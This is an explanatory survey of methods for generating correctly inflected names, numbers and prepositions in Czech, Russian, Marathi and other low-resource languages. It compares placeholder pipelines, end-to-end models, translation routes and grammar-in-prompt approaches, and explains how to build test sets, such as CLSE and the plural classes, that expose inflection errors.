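Delexicalisation lets a model learn from a few thousand examples, because it trains on the placeholder "X-name" instead of hundreds of restaurant names. But in the Czech restaurant data that Dušek and Jurčíček made from an English set, each value appears in 3.84 forms on average, so the system also has to choose the form that fits each placeholder.

One of their solutions used a language model to choose the form of each value. The program keeps a list of each value's possible forms. At each placeholder, the language model estimates how probable each form is given the words before and after the placeholder, and the program inserts the most probable one. For comparison, they also tried always inserting the form that was most frequent in the training data.

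Their other solution changed what the generator writes. Instead of finished words, it produces each lemma followed by a tag that gives the case, number, gender and so on. A morphological generator, which is a program with a dictionary of inflected forms, then turns each pair into a word. This is how the system builds the Czech for "Are you looking for a suitable restaurant for breakfast?":

| Lemma | Tag, in words | Finished word |
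|---|---|---|
| hledat ("look for") | verb, present, second person, formal | Hledáte |
| vhodný ("suitable") | adjective, feminine, singular, accusative | vhodnou |
| restaurace ("restaurant") | noun, feminine, singular, accusative | restauraci |
| na ("for") | preposition that takes the accusative | na |
| placeholder for the meal (snídaně, "breakfast") | noun, feminine, singular, accusative | snídani |

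The generator has less to learn when it produces lemmas instead of inflected forms, because the Czech data, excluding slot values, contains 962 different word forms but only 532 lemmas. The placeholder also has a tag, so the program can limit its choice to forms of the value that match the tag.

Dušek and Jurčíček then checked 100 outputs of each version by hand, without knowing which version had produced them. One sentence could contain several errors:

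| Input | Generator writes | Form chosen by | Wrong form of a value | No form fits | Other fluency errors | Repetition | Semantic errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | word forms | frequency | 57 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 81 |
| Placeholders | word forms | language model | 25 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 49 |
| Placeholders | lemmas and tags | frequency | 45 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 75 |
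| Placeholders | lemmas and tags | language model | 6 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 36 |
| Real values | word forms | language model | 10 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 14 | 49 |
| Real values | lemmas and tags | language model | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 33 |

With placeholders in the input, wrong forms fell from 57 to 6 when the system used both the tags and the language model. The language model alone cut the number to 25, while the tags alone only cut it to 45. The tags may have helped so little because they include gender, and a generator that works with placeholders has no information about the gender of the values that will replace them. When no form matches the tag, the program picks the most frequent form from a wider set, and that form is often wrong.

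Semantic errors, such as leaving out a fact, rose from 8 to 12 in 100 outputs. That difference could easily be chance, but the share of missing or extra placeholders across the whole test set also rose, from 0.70% to 1.85% on average over five training runs, which suggests that the increase in semantic errors is real.

A better choice of form can't fix the 11 cases in which no form fits. In Prague, "in Karlín" is *v Karlíně* but "in Malá Strana" is *na Malé Straně*. Once the generator has written *v* before the placeholder, no form of Malá Strana is correct. Numbers cause similar trouble, because Czech has *2 restaurace* but *5 restaurací*. The same error would occur in Russian with Malta, which takes *na*.

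Putting the real values in the generator's input reduced these cases to between 4 and 6, but it raised semantic errors to 14 or 15 and added repetitions. The best version with real values made 33 errors in total, compared with 36 for the best version with placeholders. Because the totals are so close, the choice depends on which errors do more harm, and a missing or wrong phone number or price is worse than a clumsy preposition.

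All these versions need a list of forms for every value, and two of the three best also need a morphological generator. Kale and Roy object that such lists are hard to maintain for films, people and restaurants because new names appear all the time, and that few low-resource languages have the linguists or tools to build them. For example, a finite-state analyser for Marathi like the one by Ravishankar and Tyers can in principle run in reverse to produce forms from lemmas, but its lexicon has large gaps.

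### End-to-end generation

An end-to-end system is a single model that reads the fields and writes the finished sentence, without placeholders or lists. Because the same model writes the preposition, the name and the verb, it can in principle make them fit each other, which would solve the problem of Karlín and Malá Strana. Learning to do this from a small dataset is difficult, and Kale and Roy tested whether a model can learn most of it from other text first.

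They compared three ways of preparing a model for the Czech restaurant task. One model started from nothing. Another first practised on Czech and English text by restoring missing stretches of sentences, a method called MASS, which is unsupervised because it needs no translations. The third first learned to translate between English and Czech from 57 million sentence pairs. The figures are slot error rates, the share of outputs in which at least one value is missing or garbled:

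| First stage of training | 100 restaurant examples | 1,000 examples | All examples (about 3,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 70.19% | 63.18% |
| Restoring missing text | 78.74% | 66.15% | 24.82% |
| Translation | 31.82% | 4.51% | 1.9% |

Learning to translate helps because the fields are in English, so the task is partly translation. The model that had learned to translate did far better with 1,000 restaurant examples than the MASS model did with the full set. With the full set, the translation model did slightly better than Dušek and Jurčíček's pipeline, which had a slot error rate of 2.75% by the same measure.

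In the simulated low-resource condition, with 570,000 sentence pairs, the rate rose to 12.47%, still about half that of the MASS model, which was pretrained on about 1.6 billion tokens. But the simulation changed only the number of pairs. A real low-resource language would often also have noisier translations, and probably wouldn't have a set of 3,600 restaurant sentences for the final stage of training.

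In this experiment, the MASS model was almost as fluent as the translation model but less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters scored the MASS model at 4.77 for fluency and the translation model at 4.83, a trivial difference. They accepted 90% of the MASS model's outputs as accurate, compared with 97.5% of the translation model's. End-to-end systems typically fail in this way, producing a fluent sentence with a wrong fact, such as the wrong restaurant.

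The problem is worst with values that don't appear in the training data. Kale and Roy made 100 new inputs with 200 slots, filled with names, foods and numbers from outside the restaurant data. The MASS model included none of these values in its sentences and often wrote names from its training data instead. The translation model included 91.5% of the values. It included 67 of 70 restaurant names, but only 14 of 20 numbers of restaurants and 6 of 10 types of food, and one output changed 15 restaurants to 135.

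These figures measure whether a value appears, not whether its form is right. In one output that Kale and Roy marked as correct, the Prague Astronomical Clock appears as *Pražské astronomické hodiny* after the word for "near". The Czech word for a clock, *hodiny*, is always plural, and "near" requires the genitive, so the phrase should be *Pražských astronomických hodin*. The model instead wrote the genitive of "Prague astronomical hour". The 1.9% therefore can't be compared with the 6 wrong forms in 100 that Dušek and Jurčíček counted. Neither paper shows which of the two designs inflects better.

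### Writing directly or through English

Large language models can write sentences from data fields without training on the task. When a model handles the target language badly, it can write the sentence in English, and a machine translation system can then translate it.

Generating a sentence in English and then translating it loses information that English doesn't express. "I found seven restaurants" doesn't show the speaker's gender, which determines whether the Czech should be *našel jsem* (male) or *našla jsem* (female), and a voice assistant that switches between them sounds broken. "You" may be formal or informal. A name that is also a word can be translated by mistake, as when *Pivo* became the Marathi word for "beer". Errors in the English also carry over into the translation, which the developer may not be able to read.

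The largest direct test of the two routes was a public competition. Cripwell, Belz and colleagues (2023), in *The 2023 WebNLG Shared Task on Low Resource Languages*, describe how teams generated Irish, Welsh, Maltese, Breton and Russian from sets of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, for instance that a company has its base in Ireland. For the first four languages, the organisers supplied 13,211 training examples with texts from a machine translation system, and hired professional translators for the test texts. Irish drew the widest range of designs. Professional translators rated 100 outputs of each system for fluency, from 1 to 5, and judged whether the text added or left out any facts:

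| Irish system | Fluency | Added nothing | Left out nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 4.07 | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 writes English, Google Translate translates | 3.83 | 83% | 85% |
| Small English generator, then an open translation model | 3.39 | 65% | 58% |
| Hand-written rules | 3.35 | 84% | 81% |
| Direct generation, trained on machine-translated examples | 2.98 | 55% | 51% |

GPT-3.5 combined with Google Translate ranked first among the systems in Irish, Welsh and Maltese, although nobody had trained it for the task. Raters' scores for its texts did not differ significantly from their scores for the human texts, but with 100 outputs a moderate difference could go undetected.

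The team behind it also tried having the language model write the target language directly. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages*, give these chrF++ scores, out of 100, for GPT-3.5 with a few examples in the prompt:

| Language | Direct | English, then Google Translate | English, then Alibaba Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 43.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 |
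| Welsh | 47.4 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Maltese | 45.4 | 52.5 | 48.7 |
| Breton | 44.7 | not available | 35.0 |

Generating English text and then translating it worked better than direct generation in three languages but clearly worse in Breton, which Google Translate did not offer at the time. The English sentences were equally good in all four cases, so the quality of the translation limits this approach. These results come from GPT-3.5, an old model. Burkert and colleagues found that newer models have improved most in the languages with the least text, so direct generation has probably improved relative to translation since then.

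Smaller models that learn from examples also inherit the translator's faults, through their training text. Kumar, Obaid ul Islam and Dušek (2023), in *Better Translation + Split and Generate for Multilingual RDF-to-Text*, entered a version of mT5, a multilingual model, that wrote each language directly. The organisers' machine-translated training texts were often incomplete, so they translated them again, sentence by sentence, with the stronger open model NLLB. This raised the chrF++ score from 27 to 43 in Irish and from 29 to 44 in Welsh, more than any change to the model did. Using NLLB to translate the finished output of an English system scored higher still, at 46 and 48. If a good translator is the only source of training text, translating at the end seems to work better than training on its translations.

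The order was reversed for Russian, where two systems that wrote Russian directly scored 69 on chrF++ and the one that translated from English scored 57. The direct systems could learn from 5,573 Russian examples that were good enough to use as they were. Part of the gap may also come from the translating system's small English generator and reduced version of NLLB. The organisers could not get reliable human ratings for Russian, so there is no good check on the automatic scores.

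*XF2T* (Sagare, Abhishek and colleagues, 2023) trained models to write biographical sentences in English and 11 Indian languages, including Marathi, from facts in Wikidata, a public database. The Marathi training data consisted of about 19,000 sentences from Wikipedia. A single mT5 model that wrote all the languages directly averaged 57.3 on chrF++, while writing English and translating it averaged 49.1. Separate models for each language averaged 52.9, so most languages seem to have gained from sharing a model.

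These results conflict with those for Irish, Welsh and Maltese, perhaps partly because of the test texts. The WebNLG test texts for those languages were translated from English, so they tend to resemble the output of the winning systems, which used translation. In Sagare and colleagues' study, the training and test texts both came from Wikipedia, which gave the winning model an advantage because it had learned Wikipedia's style.

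Raters gave Sagare and colleagues' best model 4.70 out of 5 for fluency in Marathi. This doesn't show that the model can inflect names, because their Marathi sample follows the pattern "X was a French writer", in which the name is the subject and stays in its lemma form. The model might get a name wrong when it has to be inflected, as in the Marathi for "in Pune".

### Direct Marathi against translated Marathi

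Human ratings without a reference text avoid the bias in both tests. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, collected such ratings when the Indian company Krutrim was producing artificial text to train language models on. Their raters compared long texts, such as textbook sections and blog posts, that six models had either written in the target language or written in English for a translator. The raters did not know which model had produced a text. These are the Marathi scores, from 1 to 5:

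| Model | Grammar and readability, direct | Grammar and readability, through English | Factual accuracy, direct | Factual accuracy, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
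| Average | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Writing directly in Marathi produced better grammar than going through English with all six models, while factual accuracy was the same on average. Averaged over all five criteria (grammar, factual accuracy, following the prompt, general quality and length), direct writing scored higher with every model except Llama 3.3. This is the best available evidence for Marathi, but the results for Irish, Welsh and Maltese were the opposite.

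The evidence is still thin. All the Marathi scores are multiples of 0.1, which is consistent with each being an average of about ten ratings, so small differences mean little. The six comparisons also aren't independent, because a weak translator would lower the scores of all the translated versions. Nor does the result hold for every Indian language. In Kannada, five of the six models scored slightly higher for grammar when their text was translated from English.

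One error specific to direct writing is drifting into another language. Manoj and colleagues found that models told to write Hindi sometimes produced Marathi or Sanskrit, and that a news article about the state of Telangana could lead a model to write Telugu when the prompt required Gujarati. Testers should check the output language before counting endings, because a well-formed word from the wrong language can pass for a correct one.

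### Hand-written grammars and inflection lexicons

The rule-based Irish system in the WebNLG competition chooses words for each fact, builds an Irish sentence from uninflected words, inflects them, and tidies up the result. Raters found its facts about as reliable as those in the human texts, but its fluency score of 3.35 was significantly below that of GPT-3.5 with Google Translate. Rules that state each kind of fact in a set way rarely drop a fact, but they produce stiff prose. Sagare and colleagues describe a related weakness in older template systems, which they call brittle because such systems don't generalise to new kinds of input.

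Writing a grammar for one product takes a lot of work, so several projects try to make that work reusable. Grammatical Framework is a programming language in which linguists describe the meaning of a sentence once, as an abstract tree, and then write rules for each language that turn the tree into words. Abstract Wikipedia, a Wikimedia Foundation project, applies a similar idea to encyclopedia articles, using word forms from Wikidata and small programs that anyone can contribute. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, has a working group on software and lexicons for inflecting words inside messages. The Unicode project is closest to the restaurant assistant's problem because it keeps the template but lets the program insert the prepositional form of "Moscow" instead of copying the name unchanged.

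With all of these, the rules usually cover the regular patterns and the errors come from the lexicon, where a new name may be missing or have the wrong gender. A program can guess the forms of an unknown name from its spelling, as Sadykov and Zhukov's Russian program does, but it can't reliably guess the preposition or whether the name refers to a woman. Because the program applies the same rule each time, one wrong entry produces the same error in every sentence that uses it, and correcting the entry fixes them all, which isn't guaranteed with a neural model.

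### Grammar rules in the prompt

A language model can also receive the rules as text. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) tested this on Tulu, a Dravidian language with more than two million speakers and almost no digital text. Tulu speakers often use the script of Kannada, the region's dominant language. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for Tulu in that script, 88% of its answers were entirely in Kannada.

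They moved to Latin letters and built up a prompt of about 2,800 tokens. It contains tables of pronouns, case endings and verb forms, a list of 50 Kannada words to avoid with their Tulu equivalents, 10 to 15 example exchanges, and instructions to check the answer. Three native speakers helped write the rules. A program then checked the grammar of answers to 100 test questions:

| Model | Simple request for Tulu | With grammar rules | With rules and forbidden words | Full prompt |
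|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 63% | 72% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 62% | 70% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 58% | 65% | 78% |

To test whether the models were using the rules, Devadiga and Chopra gave Gemini a prompt with false ones, for instance with the endings for direct and indirect objects swapped. Its accuracy dropped from 85% to 38%. This is good evidence that the model followed the rules in its prompt, which also means that a mistake in them will appear in the output.

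The percentages are probably too favourable. The checking program uses the same rules as the prompt, and those rules covered only 87% of the case marking in 200 authentic sentences, so the program can miss errors in the rest. The native speakers who rated the answers had also supplied the rules. Their average score for grammar rose from 2.1 to 4.3 out of 5, but they gave only 3.6 for fluency and thought the answers often sounded translated. The remaining errors included endings that models applied too widely, verbs that did not agree and the wrong level of formality. All three models are now old, and stronger ones may need less help or use the rules better.

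Evidence from translation is less encouraging. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar* (2024) examined an earlier claim that a model could learn to translate Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from its training data, by reading a grammar book. The study separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences. Adding the explanations to the examples raised chrF++ by a non-significant 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation from Kalamang. Removing the examples lowered the score by up to 8 points.

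In Tulu, by contrast, the grammar rules mattered more than the examples. Removing the rules from the full prompt lowered accuracy from 82% to 63%, averaged over the three models, while removing the examples lowered it only to 79%. Much of this difference from the Kalamang result may come from the measures used. The Tulu program checks endings and word order, while a wrong ending barely changes a chrF++ score. The Kalamang study also found that a summary of grammatical features helped models judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Rules may therefore improve endings even where they don't improve a translation score.

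Sending a long grammar with every request is also expensive. *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) describes a way to shorten it for Southern Quechua, an agglutinative language of the Andes. A program splits the source sentence into stems and affixes, looks up each affix in a teaching grammar, and puts only the matching sections in the prompt. This works when Quechua is the source, but a restaurant assistant starts from English fields, which have no target-language affixes to look up. It would have to find the rules by the type of name and its role in the sentence. For "in Pune", the prompt might contain the rule for Marathi place names that end in *-e*, with *Punyat* as an example. A tester can check whether such a rule has any effect by supplying a false one, as in the Tulu experiment.

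### Matching the design to the data and tools

The right design depends less on how complex the grammar is than on what already exists for the language:

| What is available | Design to try first | Errors to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A short, fixed list of values and a speaker to inflect them | Templates with stored forms | Prepositions and verbs that should change with the value |
| A morphological generator, lists of forms and a few thousand examples | Lemmas and tags, with a language model to choose the form | Missing facts, and sentences into which no form fits |
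| Millions of sentence pairs with English but few task examples | End-to-end generation after translation training | Wrong numbers and wrong forms of new names |
| A language model that already writes the language well | Direct generation | Rare names, and drift into related languages |
| A good translator but a language model that writes the language badly | English, then translation | Translated names, gender and formality |
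| Linguists, but no good translator or model | Hand-written grammar | Stiff sentences and gaps in the lexicon |
| Speakers who can describe the grammar, but almost no text | Grammar rules in the prompt | Mistakes in the rules, and words from a dominant neighbouring language |

Russian has nearly everything in the first column, so the choice of system can depend on cost and the harm from each kind of error. A bank that reads out account balances may prefer templates with stored forms, because a wrong amount is worse than a stiff sentence. For open lists such as films or restaurants, a large language model saves the work of maintaining stored forms, but it needs more testing on rare names.

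In Marathi, the evidence favours direct generation by a large language model, perhaps with rules for names whose stems change. But that evidence comes from one set of ratings of long texts, and both models and translators change quickly. A tester can find out which route works better for a particular product by running both on the same inputs and counting wrong forms and wrong facts separately. In BhashaKritika's Marathi ratings, the route changed the grammar score by 0.7 points on average and the factual score by almost nothing, so a single overall score would have hidden most of the difference.

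## Choosing inputs that expose inflection errors

Testers can count wrong forms only if the inputs give a system the chance to produce them. Many inputs don't, because they were first written in English. *GEMv2* (Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) gathers 40 datasets for testing text generation, of which 28 include English, six Russian, two Czech and one Marathi. People who need a Czech or Marathi test will therefore often translate an English one, and the translation keeps names, numbers and sentence patterns chosen without regard to Czech or Marathi grammar.

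### What a translated test set misses

Suppose a program writes "in X" in Russian by a crude rule. It writes *v*, changes a final *-a* to *-e*, adds *-e* after a final consonant and leaves every other name unchanged. For London, Paris, Berlin, Madrid, Vienna, Warsaw and Prague, this gives the correct forms *v Londone*, *v Parizhe*, *v Berline*, *v Madride*, *v Vene*, *v Varshave* and *v Prage*. The program would get a perfect score on a test with these seven capitals, but it would get Kazan and Malta wrong, where the correct forms are *v Kazani* and *na Mal'te*.

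Some American names, such as San Francisco, San Jose and Chicago, do not inflect in Russian, so even a program that copies every name unchanged gets them right. Translators can also hide the problem by putting a noun such as "restaurant" before a foreign name. The reference text then contains no inflected name, so a system that can't inflect names may match it perfectly.

If a test repeats sentence patterns from the training data, a system can reproduce a memorised sentence whose endings were already right. The English restaurant data that Dušek and Jurčíček later translated into Czech had this problem, because many combinations of fields appeared in both the training and test sets.

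*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a program that uses delexicalisation to protect privacy. The program replaces personal data with placeholders, sends the document to a language model, and puts the real values back into the answer. In British English it restored at least 99% of all placeholders correctly. In Russian it restored only 94.6% of the placeholders for names, mainly because it produced wrong forms of surnames. The test documents were artificial, but their Russian names appeared in every grammatical case, so the test could expose these errors.

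An earlier round of the same project had overstated the Russian result. The checking script compared each restored name only with the value the program had stored, so it could not detect a surname stored wrongly. Beskorovainyi then changed the script to also check against the name in the original document. A tester who takes the correct forms from the system under test, or from the lexicon it uses, will make the same mistake.

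### Linguistic signatures

The CLSE corpus offers a more systematic way to choose names. Chuklin and colleagues began with the Google Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things in which each entry has one or more semantic types, such as City, Airline or Person. Linguists then annotated popular entries in their native languages with the information a template would need about each name, such as its gender, its number, whether it takes an article and which prepositions go with it. A second linguist usually reviewed the annotations.

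The list of these properties for one name in one language is its linguistic signature. Here are three shortened examples:

| Language | Name | Semantic type | Signature, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Suisse (Switzerland) | Country | singular, feminine, does not begin with a vowel |
| German | Champions League | Event | singular, feminine, definite article, *in* for location, *nach* for direction |
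| Russian | Saratovskie avialinii (Saratov Airlines) | Corporation | plural, nominative, *k* for "towards", *s* for "with", *o* for "about", *v* for "in" |

The next step is to group the names by language, semantic type and signature. For example, all feminine singular French country names that begin with a consonant form one group. A tester can then draw one name from each group, so that rare kinds of name are tested as much as common ones.

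The number of possible signatures is the product of the number of values for each property. For example, three genders, two numbers and two values for animacy give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible signatures. Many combinations don't occur or don't matter. Russian plural names hardly need a gender, because adjectives and past-tense verbs have only one plural form for all three genders. The full corpus has 222 different signatures across 34 languages and 74 semantic types. It contains 13,649 different entities in 80,893 entries, since one entity can appear in several languages and under several types.

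The most useful names differ from language to language, so the corpus uses different names for each. This helps find errors within a language but makes scores harder to compare across languages, since the Russian names may be harder than the French ones. The simplest remedy is to use two sets, one with the same names in every language for comparisons and one with names chosen by signature for finding errors.

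A signature can only separate names by the properties it contains. Moscow (*Moskva*) and Kazan (*Kazan'*) are both feminine, singular and inanimate, and both take *v*, but their endings differ. A tester who groups names by these properties alone might sample only Moscow and miss the other ending. For Russian, the inflection class (the set of endings a noun takes) is worth adding. For Marathi, where the corpus has only six attributes, the most useful addition would be how the stem changes before a suffix.

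Every form of a popular name like *Moskva* probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so a correct *v Moskve* may only show that the model has memorised the phrase. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026), a 500-item test of Greek inflection, favours less frequent words for this reason. A tester can check for memorisation within each group by pairing a famous name with an obscure one. If a system gets *v Moskve* right but fails on Vologda (*v Vologde*), which belongs to the same class, it has probably memorised forms instead of learning the rule.

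### The conference template

To show how the choice of names affects a score, Chuklin and colleagues filled the English template "EMNLP will be held in X" with places from two lists. One was a general list of 20 administrative areas from Wikidata, and the other had the 17 areas in CLSE with different English signatures.

| | 20 places from Wikidata | 17 places from CLSE |
|---|---|---|
| "the" is missing | 1 | 6 |
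| "in" is the wrong preposition | 0 | 3 |
| Grammatical sentences, as printed | 95% | 47% |
| Grammatical sentences, from the error counts | 95% | 53% |

The printed 47% doesn't match the error counts. There are nine mistakes, but according to a note, two are in the same sentence. Eight of the 17 sentences are therefore faulty and nine are correct, which gives 53% (9 ÷ 17). Counting each mistake as a separate sentence gives the printed figure (8 ÷ 17). The gap between the two lists is large either way.

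The Wikidata list exposed even the single error only by luck. The list gave the name as "The Bahamas", with the article, so the finished sentence would have been correct and the template would have scored 100%.

A random list often misses rare kinds of names. If a fraction *p* of all names belongs to some class, the probability that *n* randomly chosen names include none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

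A random sample of 20 names has a 36% chance of including none from a class that makes up 5% of names, and an 82% chance if the class makes up 1%. For a 95% chance of including at least one name from the 1% class, a tester would need 299 random names, but only one if choosing by signature.

CLSE deliberately contains more awkward names than people normally ask about, so neither 47% nor 53% is an estimate of how often users would see an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of requests involve ordinary names, which a system gets wrong 2% of the time, and 10% involve names that need an unusual preposition, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. Users see an error in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8% of replies, while the plain average of the two classes is 21%. Developers can use the rate for each class to decide what to fix, but to estimate what users see, testers have to weight each class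 by how often people ask about it.

### From names to dialogues

Names on a list need sentences around them before they can serve as a test. For these sentences, Chuklin and colleagues used the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD), a collection of English conversations between users and a virtual assistant. The result, SGD-CLSE, covers French, Russian and Marathi.

"CLSE: Corpus of Linguistically Significant Entities" kept only the assistant's turns that mention a name and sorted them into 707 patterns, each a combination of service, action and slots, such as a restaurant service offering a restaurant and its city. It turned "How would you like Bazille, which is situated in San Jose?" into a template with gaps for the restaurant and the city. It then matched each gap to a semantic type, filled it with random CLSE names for the target language, and gave the finished English sentences to professional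 translators.

Filling in the templates before translating them matters because no single translation fits every city. A translator who sees the actual city can choose the right preposition and form and adjust the verb, instead of guessing at the endings. Some of the filled-in English sentences were awkward, but this did not harm the translations.

The researchers planned to make three versions of each pattern, two for training and one for testing. They dropped patterns that had only one distinct version. The final test has 233 French, 236 Russian and 234 Marathi sentences, so it covers only about a third of the 707 patterns. It tests how the system handles names, because the system has already seen each pattern in training and only the values change.

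A further 277 sentences come from SGD's own test set and describe situations that do not occur in the training data. They keep their original names, which were not chosen for their grammar. A system may score worse on these sentences because the situations are new, or score well because none of the names are difficult. Neither part of the dataset combines new situations with carefully chosen names.

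The Marathi test has another weakness, which comes from the same shortage of resources that makes the language hard for systems. The Marathi annotations were of lower quality than the Hindi ones, and in trials the Hindi names led to better sentences, so the researchers used Hindi names as a stand-in because the two languages are closely related. The translations are still in Marathi, but the names vary by the standards of Hindi grammar. Hindi has no neuter gender, and it writes "in" as a separate word, as in *Mumbai mein* ("in Mumbai") and *Pune mein* ("in Pune"). These forms give a Hindi signature no basis for separating the two cities, even though Marathi changes the stem of only one of them.

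### The Czech restaurant data

Dušek and Jurčíček started from an English dataset of 5,192 pairs of input and sentence about restaurants in San Francisco. To deal with the problem of foreign names, they replaced the restaurants, neighbourhoods, streets, landmarks and types of food with ones from Prague before translation, so that most names would be ones that Czech speakers inflect.

The 15 restaurant names cover several kinds of behaviour:

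| Restaurant | Type of name | Forms |
|---|---|---|
| Ananta | feminine | Ananta, Ananty, Anantě, Anantu, Anantou |
| BarBar | masculine | BarBar, BarBaru, BarBarem |
| Místo | neuter | Místo, Místa, Místu, Místě, Místem |
| Café Savoy | neuter, does not inflect | Café Savoy |
| U Konšelů | begins with a preposition, does not inflect | U Konšelů |

Six translators then wrote the Czech sentences. They were asked to use fluent spoken Czech, vary the wording, inflect names where needed, address the user formally, and use feminine forms when the assistant refers to itself. Without the last rule, a test could mark a system wrong for writing the masculine *našel jsem* ("I found") where the reference has the feminine *našla jsem*.

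To check the translations, the researchers generated a list of possible forms for every slot value and corrected it by hand. A script then looked for one of these forms in each sentence. When it found none, the researchers added a form they had overlooked or repaired the translation. The list also serves as an answer key, and Dušek published inflection tables along with the data. The check accepts any form on the list, so a translator who avoided inflection by writing "in the restaurant Ananta" would still pass.

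These are the resulting figures, with slot values left out of the counts of lemmas and word forms:

| | English original | Czech version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of input and sentence | 5,192 | 5,192 |
| Different sentences, with placeholders | 2,648 | 2,752 |
| Different lemmas | 399 | 532 |
| Different word forms | 455 | 962 |
| Average forms per slot value | 1 | 3.84 |

The English data has about 1.1 word forms per lemma and the Czech data 1.8. The larger difference is that slot values never change form in the English data but do in the Czech. The Czech data also includes numbers that change the case of the counted noun and neighbourhood names that take the preposition *na* instead of *v*.

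The researchers also divided the data differently. They put each of the 248 combinations of action and slots into only one part, with 144 for training, 51 for development and 53 for testing. A system therefore can't succeed by repeating a sentence pattern from training, though it can still memorize that *Ananta* becomes *Anantě*, because the same short list of restaurants appears in all three parts.

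The Czech test has new patterns with familiar names, while the main SGD-CLSE test has familiar patterns with newly drawn names. Testers with enough resources should include new patterns and new names, both separately and together. If errors rise only when the names are new, the system has not learned the rules of inflection. If they rise only when the pattern is new, the cause is probably something else, such as the order of the facts or the choice of verb.

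### Numbers

CLSE contains no numbers, but numbers fill slots too, and English is a poor guide to which ones to test. An English program only has to tell 1 from everything else. Unicode's *language plural rules*, a reference table for software developers, divides numbers into classes by the form of the noun they require. Russian has four classes, and the table gives a test phrase for each, meaning roughly "out of N books in N days":

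| Numbers | Test phrase |
|---|---|
| 1, 21, 31, 101 | iz 1 knigi za 1 den' |
| 2–4, 22–24, 32–34 | iz 2 knig za 2 dnya |
| 0, 5–20, 25–30 | iz 5 knig za 5 dney |
| Decimals, such as 1.5 | iz 1,5 knigi za 1,5 dnya |

The phrases contain two nouns so that the combination of noun forms is different in each of the four rows. Neither noun would be enough alone, because the word for "books" has the same form after 2 and 5, and the word for "days" has the same form after 2 and 1.5.

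An English dataset in which people book tables for two, three or four covers just one of these classes. The numbers 1, 2, 5, 11, 21 and 1.5 cover all of them and expose two common shortcuts. A program that looks only at the last digit will treat 11 like 1, and a program that uses the singular only for 1 will get 21 wrong.

Even people who write plural rules can easily forget decimals. Unicode's *Plural Rules*, a guide to working out a language's plural classes, includes a sample bug report about draft Ukrainian rules that put 1.31 in the same class as 5. The two numbers need different noun forms, as in *5 dniv* ("5 days") and *1.31 dnya*.

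Marathi has only two classes for counting, 1 and everything else, so the long Russian list would be mostly redundant there. For ordinal numbers, Russian needs only one class, but Marathi needs four: one for 1, one for 2 and 3, one for 4, and one for the rest. A Marathi test of an assistant that gives directions such as "take the fourth turn on the right" should therefore include several ordinals, even if one is enough in Russian.

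### The rest of the sentence

A name shows its inflection only in certain positions. A Russian test made up of sentences like "X is a good restaurant" would reveal nothing about endings, no matter how varied the names were.

Test results can depend heavily on the grammatical position being tested. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested whether 19 models assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair than to the incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The models favored the correct sentence in 95.1% of pairs about subject-verb agreement and 84.5% of pairs about nouns after numbers. They did so in only 15.3% of pairs where the sentence addressed a person by name, which requires a special form in standard Ukrainian (*Olezhe* for *Oleh*). The only earlier Ukrainian test set of this kind covered only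 subject-verb agreement, so it would have made the same models look nearly faultless.

Agreement is also hard to build into a template translated from English. Hlavnova and Ruder (2023) discuss CheckList in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*. This widely used tool fills each gap in a sentence from a list. It can choose between "a" and "an" in English, but it can't make several words agree, as French requires in *Julien est grand* ("Julien is tall") and *Juliette est grande* ("Juliette is tall").

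Hlavnova and Ruder's own tool, M2C, lets template writers state such links. In one Russian template, three strawberries and five pineapples are on a table, and Anna eats two of the strawberries. The form of each number depends on the gender of the fruit, the form of each fruit depends on the number, and the verb "ate" is *s"yela* for Anna but would be *s"yel* for a man. The template writer enters every value with its inflected forms. M2C can also generate these forms automatically, but the accuracy of its models ranges from over 90% in many languages to 23% in Arabic. For their experiments, Hlavnova and Ruder listed all the forms by hand.

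Another approach is to translate complete English test sentences and have a program extract templates from the translations. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) describes such a method, which handles inflection by creating several templates where English has one. A third of the Hindi templates still needed correcting, and the share could well be higher for Marathi or Russian, which inflect more than Hindi. The method saves work, but a native speaker has to read every template before use.

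### A procedure and a Russian example

The following steps combine the strengths of these datasets:

1. List the slots that the product really has, and decide which positions in a sentence they fill.
2. For each slot, write down the properties that can change the name itself or the words around it. In Russian these are gender, number, animacy, inflection class and preposition. In Marathi they are gender, the last sound of the name and the change to its stem.
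3. Group real names by these properties and draw about three from each group, including at least one that is rare.
4. Write sentences that force the name into a position where its form changes. Keep some patterns out of any examples that the system will see.
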